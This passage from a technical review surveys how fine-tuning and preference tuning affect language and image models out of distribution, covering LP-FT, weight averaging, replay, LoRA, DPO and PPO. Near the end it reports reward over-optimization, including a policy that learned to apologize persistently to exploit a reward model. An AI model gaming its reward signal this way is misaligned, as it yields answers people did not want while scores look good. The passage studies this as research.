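On average, full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy in-distribution and 59% out-of-distribution, while training only a linear head on the frozen network reached 83% and 66%. LP-FT, which trains the head first and then fine-tunes the whole network, was more accurate than either method on both measures. It improved on full fine-tuning by about 1 percentage point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution.

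DomainNet accounts for about a third of the OOD gap between full fine-tuning and the frozen network. It's also the only dataset where full fine-tuning had lower ID accuracy, so it doesn't show a trade-off. Excluding it makes the OOD gap smaller but the trade-off clearer, with full fine-tuning averaging 85% ID and 60% OOD, and the frozen network averaging 82% ID and 65% OOD.

The prediction depends on good pretrained features and a large distribution shift, and Kumar and colleagues tested cases without each. With an older pretraining method whose features were 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning was more accurate on Living-17 both ID (96% against 92%) and OOD (71% against 66%). Full fine-tuning also had higher OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, where the shift is small because the datasets' creators set out to reproduce the original data.

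The evidence for the mechanism is more mixed than the accuracy results. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but in the linear model the features of perpendicular inputs don't move at all, whereas real photographs of unfamiliar bears share a lot with photographs of familiar ones. Two other checks fit the theory better. LP-FT moved the features about 20 times less than full fine-tuning did. And even when the researchers used OOD accuracy to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for the frozen network.

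### Averaging the old and new weights

Developers can also fine-tune as usual and then go partway back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, take the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and average them, weight by weight:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, with α setting the fine-tuned model's share. An α of 0 gives the original model and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Each value in between gives another model, which needs no further training and no extra computation to run.

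The main experiment used CLIP, which can classify photographs without fine-tuning by matching them to class names. The model was fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on five shifted datasets, whose images include sketches, sculptures and household objects in odd positions. One, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that an older network misclassified. Accuracies are in percent.

| Weights | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | ImageNet-A |
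|---|---|---|---|
| Original (α = 0) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuned (α = 1) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Averaged equally (α = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Best α for each column | 87.1 | 77.4 | 81.0 |

Fine-tuning alone raised ImageNet accuracy by almost 10 points and lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by 5. On a plot of shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the averaged models follow a curve that bows outward from the straight line between the two endpoints, and models near the middle of the curve beat both endpoints on both measures. The α in the last row was picked using test scores, so the row for α = 0.5 is the fairer guide. On six other shifts, averaging the two models equally raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model and lowered in-distribution accuracy by at most 0.3.

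Averaging the weights of θ₀ and θ₁ seems to work because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and stays in a region where all the models on the straight line between them are accurate. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually produces a model that does no better than guessing.

The gain from averaging is easiest to understand when fine-tuning changes only the output layer, because averaging the two models' weights is then the same as averaging their scores. Suppose that on a sketch of a lemon, the original model scores "lemon" 3 points above the closest competing label, while the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point below that label. The average puts "lemon" ahead by 1 point. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tended to have larger margins on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model tended to have larger margins on ImageNet. The average therefore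 tends to agree with whichever model is more reliable on a given image.

Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. A developer with only ImageNet scores could not have known which learning rate to use.

A more direct way to limit drift is to add a penalty, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², to the training loss. For a single weight with the loss a(θ − θ₁)², the penalty moves the best value to

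θ = (aθ₁ + λθ₀)/(a + λ)

This is the same as WiSE-FT with α = a/(a + λ). In a network with many weights, a differs from one weight to another, so the penalty leaves the weights that matter most to the new data near θ₁ and pulls the rest back toward θ₀. WiSE-FT instead moves every weight the same fraction of the way from θ₀ to θ₁. In the CLIP experiments, no penalty strength that Wortsman and colleagues tried matched the best averaged models, even though treating weights differently might be expected to help.

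WiSE-FT requires an original model that can already do the task. A deployed model that someone wants to correct meets this requirement, but a network with a new, randomly initialized output layer does not.

### Language models with a new output layer

All of these results come from image models. Among language models, classifiers and reward models are the most similar, because developers usually build them by attaching a new output layer to a pretrained network.

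The image results also hold for text classifiers. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 13 text-classification datasets and found that LP-FT beat full fine-tuning both ID and OOD. They also argue that LP-FT works partly because linear probing enlarges the output weights, which lets the model fit the data with smaller changes to its features. A training step moves the features in proportion to the size of the output weights, but the resulting change in the model's scores is proportional to the square of that size. On one dataset, linear probing raised the size of the output weights from about 1 to 25, while full fine-tuning hardly changed it.

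Large output weights can also make a model overconfident. On a sentence-inference task, the largest gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy was 64 points after LP-FT and 53 after full fine-tuning. Dividing all the output scores by a constant chosen on validation data cut these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively, without affecting accuracy.

In reward models, the benefit of freezing depends on the amount of data. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from Gemma-2B on preference pairs and tested them on held-out pairs (ID) and on two other preference datasets (OOD). The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the preferred answer higher. The last method keeps the original output layer alongside the new one and adds a small loss for generating the preferred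 answers, which helps preserve the features that text generation needs.

| Training pairs | Method | ID | HHH-Alignment (OOD) | MT-Bench (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| | Fine-tuned with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| | Fine-tuned with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
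| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| | Fine-tuned with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, fine-tuning gained 4 points in-distribution and lost almost 4 on one out-of-distribution test, though not on the other. With 40,000 or more pairs, it beat the frozen network on every test. The text loss gave the highest score on every test at every dataset size, which suggests that fine-tuning was still damaging useful features even where it outperformed freezing.

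Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, compared several ways of limiting drift in a reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B. The training labels came from a reward model built on a smaller Llama model, not from people. The numbers below are the larger model's accuracy minus the smaller model's, in percentage points, after the larger model was trained on one preference dataset and tested on that dataset (ID) and two others (OOD).

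| Method | ID | Anthropic Helpful (OOD) | UltraFeedback (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Weight averaging, α = 0.75 | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Lower-rank updates | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Penalty on feature changes | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every way of limiting drift raised both OOD scores, and three of the five also raised the ID score. The penalty on weight changes did at least as well as averaging in all three columns, the reverse of the CLIP result, so there's no reason to expect the same ranking of methods everywhere. The penalty on feature changes doesn't always help either. With Qwen models and the same training data, the larger model scored 2.6 points below the smaller one on Anthropic Helpful when trained with this penalty, while the two scored the same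 with ordinary fine-tuning. Feature drift evidently isn't the only obstacle, since the datasets' annotators also had different preferences.

The same amount of drift can also be harmless or seriously damaging, depending on the training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that narrow preference tuning brought a reward model's representations of sound and harmful answers closer together whatever the data contained, but only training on harmful preferences reversed the model's judgments in other domains.

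### Language models that keep their output layer

A language model that generates text starts fine-tuning with its pretrained output layer. In the theory, most of the damage comes from an output layer that starts far from the right values, so this kind of distortion should be milder in such a model.

Suppose the small network already has v = 2.83 and predicts 2 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and someone corrects the answer on (1, 0) to 3. Training v alone, with the features frozen, now raises the answer on (0, 1) to 3 as well. Full fine-tuning keeps v² − b₁² at 7.5 and ends with v ≈ 2.92, so the answer on (0, 1) rises only to 2.07. Which outcome is better depends on whether the correction was meant to apply to (0, 1).

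Language models still lose abilities during fine-tuning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on questions and answers about 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 new ones. They tested it on other facts that it could recall before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% after an epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format, and fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they trained only on facts the model could already recall, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the loss came from learning the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

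Their remedy, *self-distillation*, penalizes changes in the model's outputs. They train for one epoch on known facts, save a copy of the model as a "teacher", and continue with the loss

L = L_task + λ · KL(teacher's distribution ‖ model's distribution)

The second term closely resembles the KL penalty in preference tuning. With it, accuracy on the held-out facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. Low-rank updates, weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), and penalties on changes to the weights all left accuracy on the held-out facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

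Updating only the attention layers also protected the old facts, with 93% accuracy, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. Updating only the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, gave almost the same result as updating everything. Freezing the feed-forward layers could therefore work for correcting style or format, but not facts. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) finds a similar benefit from partial updates in a simplified attention model. Fine-tuning only the value matrix best preserved the model's ability to learn an opposite task from examples in the prompt.

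Kaplan and colleagues' results also differ from the linear theory in that their model got worse on inputs similar to the training data, whereas the linear network gets worse on inputs unlike it. They taught the model invented facts about either name-like entities, such as a fictional city called Bergadena, or random strings of characters. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning facts about random strings caused almost no forgetting, even with a million of them. This is presumably because the model stores related facts in overlapping representations.

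The pattern also held in more ordinary instruction tuning, on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset with answers written by an AI model. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers an AI judge preferred from 38.8% to 50.5%, but accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. With self-distillation, the judge preferred 52.3% of the model's answers, and accuracy on held-out facts was 85.2%. These results come from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, though the main results looked similar at 7 and 8 billion.

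The shared output layer can still worsen performance on old text when the new data leave out much of the old vocabulary. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) continued training English-language models on Korean text and measured how much their loss rose on the old kinds of text. The output layer has one row of weights per token, and at every step gradient descent slightly lowers the score of each token that isn't the right answer. If a token never appears in the new data, its gradients are tiny but always point in the same direction. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which turns these tiny gradients into full-sized steps.

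Freezing the affected output weights during training removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models without reducing what they learned about Korean. Raising the small constant in the denominator of Adam's update, for the output layer only, also reduced forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Resetting the affected rows after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, so in this case preventing the drift worked better than partly reversing it afterward.

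In two Pythia models fine-tuned on English instruction data from Alpaca, freezing the output layer reduced forgetting by less than 3%. Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced forgetting by 28% and 40%, but also reduced learning by 6% and 4%. Most corrections to an English-speaking assistant are probably more like Alpaca than like Korean text, and for these the evidence suggests that the feed-forward layers are a main source of forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments also suggest this.

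Better pretraining might make these side effects worse. Kumar and colleagues expected the gap in OOD accuracy between frozen and fine-tuned networks to widen as pretrained features improve. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report a related effect in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues.

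### Weight averaging beyond image classifiers

Newer tests of WiSE-FT give varied results. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the model most like CLIP, a vision-language model fine-tuned to recognize bird species. In a single training run, averaging the fine-tuned and original weights equally raised accuracy on held-out species from 71.6% to 82.3% and slightly raised accuracy on the trained species, to 91.5%.

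*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning were more likely to solve a problem within several attempts after weight averaging. The averaged models were also a better starting point for later reinforcement learning. The tests measured the skill the models were trained in, so they don't show whether averaging restores other abilities.

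In *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning OPT-1.3b on Wikipedia articles lowered its average accuracy on five unrelated tasks by 2.9 points. At equal levels of forgetting, models whose weights were constrained during training learned slightly more on average than WiSE-FT models, but with three runs each the differences could easily be due to chance.

In speech recognition, *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) found that averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original weights raised the error rate on the main held-out test, and that each step closer to the original weights raised it further. The test recordings came from sources that also supplied training data, so the result shows that averaging reduced in-distribution accuracy, but not whether it would have helped on recordings from other sources.

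Averaging after training and penalizing output drift may often lead to the same balance between new and general skills. They did in *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), which adapted a Qwen model to search videos by when events happen. With both methods, general performance depended on how close the outputs stayed to the original model's.

### Replaying old data

*Replay* mixes examples like the old data into fine-tuning. Training then minimizes a weighted average of the losses on old and new data, as it does when developers add new labels to the original training set. In the small network with a new output layer, adding the input (0, 1) with its answer 2 would eliminate the error, because b₂ would then grow along with b₁.

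Replaying a small amount of old training data during fine-tuning can greatly reduce forgetting in language models. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that forgetting fell even when pretraining data made up only 1% of the training mixture. Without enough protection against forgetting, the smallest models could lose up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also reports large reductions from replay, in both base and instruction-tuned models, but adds that forgetting still depends on how the optimizer works, even when the model has enough capacity and old data to retain everything.

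Studies differ on whether replay helps or hurts ID accuracy. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 on clinical guidelines, both with and without replayed English web text as half of the mixture. Replay consistently lowered ID accuracy, and its small OOD benefit shrank as training data grew. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), however, Kotha and Liang found that replay can improve performance on the target task, making the new data up to 2.06 times as effective.

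Both findings fit the calculation by De Silva and colleagues, in which data from another source reduce sampling noise but also pull the model away from its target. With little new data and a small share of old data, the reduction in noise can outweigh this pull. At 50% replay, the pull is likely to be stronger. The web text could also have given less protection because it was a stand-in for Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

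### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A might have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product, which is added to W₀, then has a *rank* of at most 16. Together, A and B contain about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. Developers mainly use LoRA to save memory, but the restriction could also limit side effects.

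LoRA's low rank limits the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how far it can move in them. Tomihari and Sato prove that LoRA, with suitable settings, trains a linear model much as full fine-tuning does, so there is little reason to expect LoRA to automatically protect the model's behavior on other inputs.

Experiments disagree on whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT learned several tasks in sequence and forgot 19.9% on average under full fine-tuning but only 0.6% under LoRA. But its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA (59.5%) than with full fine-tuning (64.5%), so the LoRA model had learned the tasks less well in the first place. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025)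 found about equal forgetting under the two methods. It suggests that LoRA helped in earlier work on code and mathematics because those subjects require larger changes to the model than translation does.

In the Brazilian healthcare study, LoRA on the larger training set lost 6.0 points on the out-of-distribution benchmarks, compared with 4.7 for full fine-tuning, and its in-distribution scores were also lower.

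When LoRA does limit forgetting, its effect can also depend on leaving the output layer unchanged. When Han and colleagues let training update the output layer freely while keeping low-rank updates elsewhere, forgetting rose 23-fold in one model and 16-fold in another. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reduces the forgetting that remains under LoRA by penalizing changes to the low-rank weights, most strongly for the weights that matter most to the model's earlier abilities.

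## Tuning on human preferences across domains

Preference tuning corrects a language model using people's choices between pairs of answers. It can have the same side effects as other fine-tuning. It also usually relies on a reward model to score most answers, because people can compare only a small sample. Where the reward model is wrong, tuning moves the language model toward answers people would not have chosen.

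### From comparisons to a tuned model

For each comparison, a person reads a prompt x and two answers, and picks a winner y_w over a loser y_l. Most methods assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which every answer has a hidden score r and the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than its rival wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95%. Developers fit the reward model by making the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

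L_RM = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

The language model, or *policy*, then trains to raise its score minus the KL penalty, whose strength is β. If π_ref is the reference model that the penalty holds it close to, usually the SFT model, the best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this an exponential tilting of the reference policy. The smaller β is, the stronger the tilt. Suppose all answers to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model overrates one rare kind by 0.3 points. With β = 0.05, tuning multiplies the odds of that kind by e⁶, or about 403. If it made up 1% of the reference model's answers, it makes up 80% of the tuned model's.

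Since the mistake affects only 1% of the original answers, it would hardly change the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that high held-out accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are two common algorithms for training the policy. Both sample answers from the current policy, score them with the reward model, and make the better ones more likely. PPO trains an additional network to predict the expected score, while GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

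Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets around the reward model by solving the formula for π* for the score:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into L_RM gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

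RLHF and DPO are equivalent only in an idealized setting. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, points out that the DPO loss has solutions that RLHF does not, because it constrains only the answers in the preference data. Suppose the reference model gives the winner and the loser a probability of 40% each and all other answers together 20%. A policy that gives the winner 20%, the loser 2% and everything else 78% has a lower DPO loss, because the winner is ten times as likely as the loser. But most of this policy's answers are ones that nobody compared. DPO should therefore do badly, according to the review, when the preference data cover the model's possible answers poorly.

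### New prompts and new answers

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift that can affect this process. In a *prompt shift*, users' prompts differ from those in the preference data, as when users ask for summaries of news articles but the data compares only summaries of Reddit posts. In a *response shift*, the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different source.

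Preference tuning causes a response shift by itself, because the policy's answers drift from the SFT answers that people compared. The KL penalty limits this drift but also limits how much the policy can improve.

### The first systematic comparison

Kirk and colleagues were the first to study systematically how preference tuning performs on unfamiliar inputs. Earlier researchers had almost always tested models on the kind of prompts used to tune them. Their summarizer started from LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries for supervised fine-tuning, and they trained its reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons.

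The instruction-following experiments used models that other researchers had already tuned from LLaMA 7B and tested them on three sets of instructions. The ID set was generated by the same procedure as the training instructions. The first OOD set, AlpacaEval, draws on various public datasets, and the second contains instructions with several steps that build on one another.

When GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers, the RLHF model had a higher win rate than the SFT model on every test set. Choosing RLHF over SFT therefore involved no trade-off between ID and OOD performance in these tests. It is less clear that RLHF made the models more robust to shift. The two models' win rates fell by similar amounts out of distribution on summaries and AlpacaEval, and RLHF lost much less than SFT only on the multi-step instructions. However, when GPT-4 compared the two models' answers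 directly, RLHF's advantage was about 3.5 points larger on AlpacaEval than on the ID instructions.

Kirk and colleagues also tested *best-of-16 sampling*, in which the SFT model, without further training, writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. It beat RLHF on Reddit and news summaries but lost to it on instructions. The reward model agreed with people on 75.8% of comparisons of Reddit summaries and 71.6% of those of news summaries. People also agree with one another less often about news summaries, so the reward model may not be any worse on news. If so, the drop in best-of-16's win rate on news came from the SFT model that wrote the candidates.

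A small human check gives less support to RLHF's advantage on news. Two people compared each model's summaries of 25 news articles with the reference summaries. They preferred the model's summary 30% of the time for both RLHF and SFT, while GPT-4 preferred it 24% of the time for RLHF and 8% for SFT. With so few articles, the human figures have standard errors of roughly 6 to 9 points, so they don't rule out an advantage for RLHF, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from GPT-4.

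Summaries of the same input also varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT. Kirk and colleagues measured this by having each model write 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. Summaries of *different* inputs also became slightly more alike, which suggests that RLHF favored a particular style whatever the content. Best-of-16 did not have this second effect, so using a reward model doesn't by itself explain it.

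Raising the KL penalty coefficient β lowered both the win rate and the variety of summaries of the same input. In theory, a higher β should restore variety, because the ideal policy matches the SFT model when β is very large. Training presumably ended some distance from the ideal policy, so the formula for that policy does not reliably predict the effect of changing β.

### How a small gap can mislead

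*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared five preference methods on newer models, again with Reddit posts as the source and news articles as the target. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-5-nano, the judge, preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summary to a human-written one. All the SFT and preference data came from Reddit.

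| Training | Reddit (ID) | News (OOD) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |

DPO and GRPO score nearly the same on news, but DPO's gap between Reddit and news is 28 points larger, almost entirely because it scores much higher on Reddit posts. GRPO looks better than DPO on the gap alone, but DPO would have the higher overall win rate for any user whose reading included more than about 2.5% Reddit posts. PPO's gap looks best of all, partly because PPO scores slightly lower on Reddit posts than the untuned model.

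The gap also depends on how the model performed before tuning. Llama's gap was already 29 points, and SFT and DPO together widened it by less than 3 points while raising both scores by more than 40. Some of the original gap may reflect better reference summaries for news.

Compared with the SFT model, DPO gained 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, GRPO gained 3 and 23, and PPO lost 15 on Reddit but gained 24 on news. Only PPO shows a strict trade-off, and it is the less familiar kind, in which ID performance falls as OOD performance rises. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to PPO's unstable training, which seems to have made the model forget some of what it had learned about Reddit posts during SFT.

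They describe DPO as over-specialized in the source domain. DPO trains repeatedly on a fixed set of pairs, so each step reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred answers in those pairs. GRPO and PPO instead train on fresh answers from the policy as it changes. This difference could explain why DPO did so well on Reddit, but specialization evidently did little harm on news, where DPO finished less than a point behind GRPO.

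Tuning OLMo-3-7B raised its scores on both Reddit and news but widened the gap between them from 3 to 21 points. The untuned model scored 41.8% on Reddit and 39.1% on news. After SFT on both domains and DPO on Reddit preferences, its Reddit score rose 46 points to 87.8% and its news score rose 28 points to 66.9%.

The pattern was different on other tasks. On questions from an engineering forum and a cooking forum, the gaps stayed within about 8 points, partly because the judge failed to detect answers in the wrong style. In a safety task, the source prompts were requests for help with cybercrime, and the target prompts concerned violence and physical harm. An automated filter passed 38.4% of the untuned Llama model's answers to the cybercrime prompts and 32.9% of those to the violence prompts. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime comparisons raised these figures only to 43.9% and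 39.5%.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from answers labeled good or bad instead of from pairs, did better than DPO on the same safety task. Without any violence data, KTO brought OLMo's scores to 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence, compared with 55.2% and 58.1% for DPO under the same conditions. These scores penalize unsafe answers but not needless refusals.

### Adding data from the target domain

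Developers often have news articles with summaries but no human comparisons of those summaries. Karouzos and colleagues tested several ways of using such data. News is then no longer OOD relative to the model's full training data. After SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, Llama had win rates of 61.6% on Reddit and 57.3% on news. The news win rate was 21 percentage points higher than after SFT on Reddit alone, and close to the news win rates of DPO and GRPO trained only on Reddit.

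The order of training mattered as much as the data. SFT on news and then Reddit scored 67.2% on Reddit and 56.4% on news, while the reverse order scored 61.0% and 35.2%. The model trained on news last was thus 21 points worse at summarizing news. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the late switch to news damaged the summarizing skill learned from Reddit. That explanation seems incomplete, because the Reddit score was only 6 points lower and SFT on news alone scored 54.9% on news.

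The order of training steps also affected how much DPO helped. SFT on news followed by DPO on Reddit preferences gave 67.8% on Reddit and 56.8% on news. Adding SFT on Reddit between the two steps raised the scores to 91.9% and 65.6%. This may be because DPO works better when the reference model already writes summaries like the ones people compared. Both scores were higher than those of the pipeline that used Reddit alone, so starting with news improved performance on news without lowering it on Reddit.

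#### Preferences from an AI model

The largest gains on news came from AI-made preferences. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, wrote up to three summaries of each news article, and the researchers marked each as better than the human-written summary. No person or model compared the pairs before training. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's win rates in percent, including a control in which the larger model summarized Reddit posts instead.

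| Training data | SFT: Reddit | SFT: news | DPO: Reddit | DPO: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data, Reddit | 59.57 | 36.07 | 89.87 | 58.09 |
| AI-made data, Reddit | 72.41 | 44.15 | 90.52 | 62.88 |
| AI-made data, news | 95.70 | 83.37 | 95.79 | 78.50 |

For DPO, replacing the human Reddit data with AI-generated Reddit data raised the news score by about 5 points, and switching to AI-generated news data added nearly 16 more. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from training on the target domain, but domain can't be the whole explanation. After SFT, the model trained on AI-written news summaries scored 23 points higher even on Reddit posts than the one trained on AI-written Reddit summaries. The amount of data doesn't explain this gap, because SFT on a tenth of the news data still gave 92.8% on Reddit and 83.7% on news.

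The test also closely resembles the training. The AI-made pairs teach the smaller model to prefer the larger model's summaries to human-written ones, and the win rate measures how often a judge prefers the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones. In a check of 200 pairs, the same judge preferred the larger model's news summary 96.5% of the time. The high scores therefore show that the smaller model learned to write summaries that GPT-5-nano prefers, but readers of news may want something different.

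#### One template for every article

Models trained on the AI-made data often wrote summaries to a template. Their summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football refereeing all begin with "The article discusses" and go on to what the author argues or describes and what the article recommends. This sequence of phrases appeared in about 10% of their summaries, close to the larger model's rate of 10.5%, but in only about 0.2% of summaries written by humans or by models trained on Reddit. The repetition does not lower the win rate because the judge evaluates one summary at a time, and each is fluent.

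With some methods, repeated summaries of the same article also became nearly identical. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in meaning as 1 minus the average similarity among 16 summaries. After training on Reddit, it was 0.46 for SFT, 0.35 for GRPO, 0.24 for DPO and 0.21 for PPO. With the AI-made news data, it fell to 0.07 for SFT and DPO but was 0.25 for GRPO and 0.22 for PPO. They suggest that training on the policy's own answers, together with the KL penalty, kept GRPO and PPO from adopting the larger model's template. But PPO had the lowest variety after training on Reddit, so training on the policy's own answers doesn't always preserve variety.

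A reader who wants one accurate summary of an article loses little if the model would write nearly the same summary again. Low variety matters more in fiction or brainstorming, and even in news, readers can tire of summaries that follow the same template for unrelated articles.

### When the reward model meets new answers

If tuning goes on long enough, it can lead to *over-optimization*, where the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Leo Gao and colleagues studied this by using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters and training a smaller reward model on its labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes such failures to the shift in responses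 that tuning causes.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologized persistently, its scores rose, and training eventually collapsed.

More comparisons of the original answers don't necessarily improve out-of-distribution accuracy. Suppose an answer's quality is 4x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words, so quality peaks at 200 words. The reward model can fit only a straight line. On the training answers, which have up to 100 words, the best line rises by 3 points per hundred words, so the policy learns to write longer and longer answers. On answers of 200 to 300 words, which the reward model was not trained on, the best line falls by 1 point per hundred words. A million more comparisons of short answers would only make the estimate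 of the first slope more precise.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a general version of this. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly may lead to a suboptimal policy even with unlimited data from the SFT model. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy is likely to write:

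w = [π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x)] / [π_SFT(y_w|x) · π_SFT(y_l|x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write the preferred answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets six times the weight. This requires no new labels, but it can work only if the old data include some answers like the new ones. In the length example, reweighting answers under 100 words cannot show that quality falls after 200 words.

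Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries, with a gold reward model in place of human judges. They alternated between tuning the policy and retraining the reward model, for three rounds of tuning. With Pythia 1B, the method raised the win rate from 62.9% under ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. With feedback from GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

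Reweighting may account for only a small part of these gains. In each round, the method also computes the KL penalty relative to the previous round's policy instead of the SFT model. In a separate comparison with one run per method, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only this change scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The weights were also nearly equal. To keep a few pairs from dominating, the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become 1,000 times as likely would count less than 1% more.

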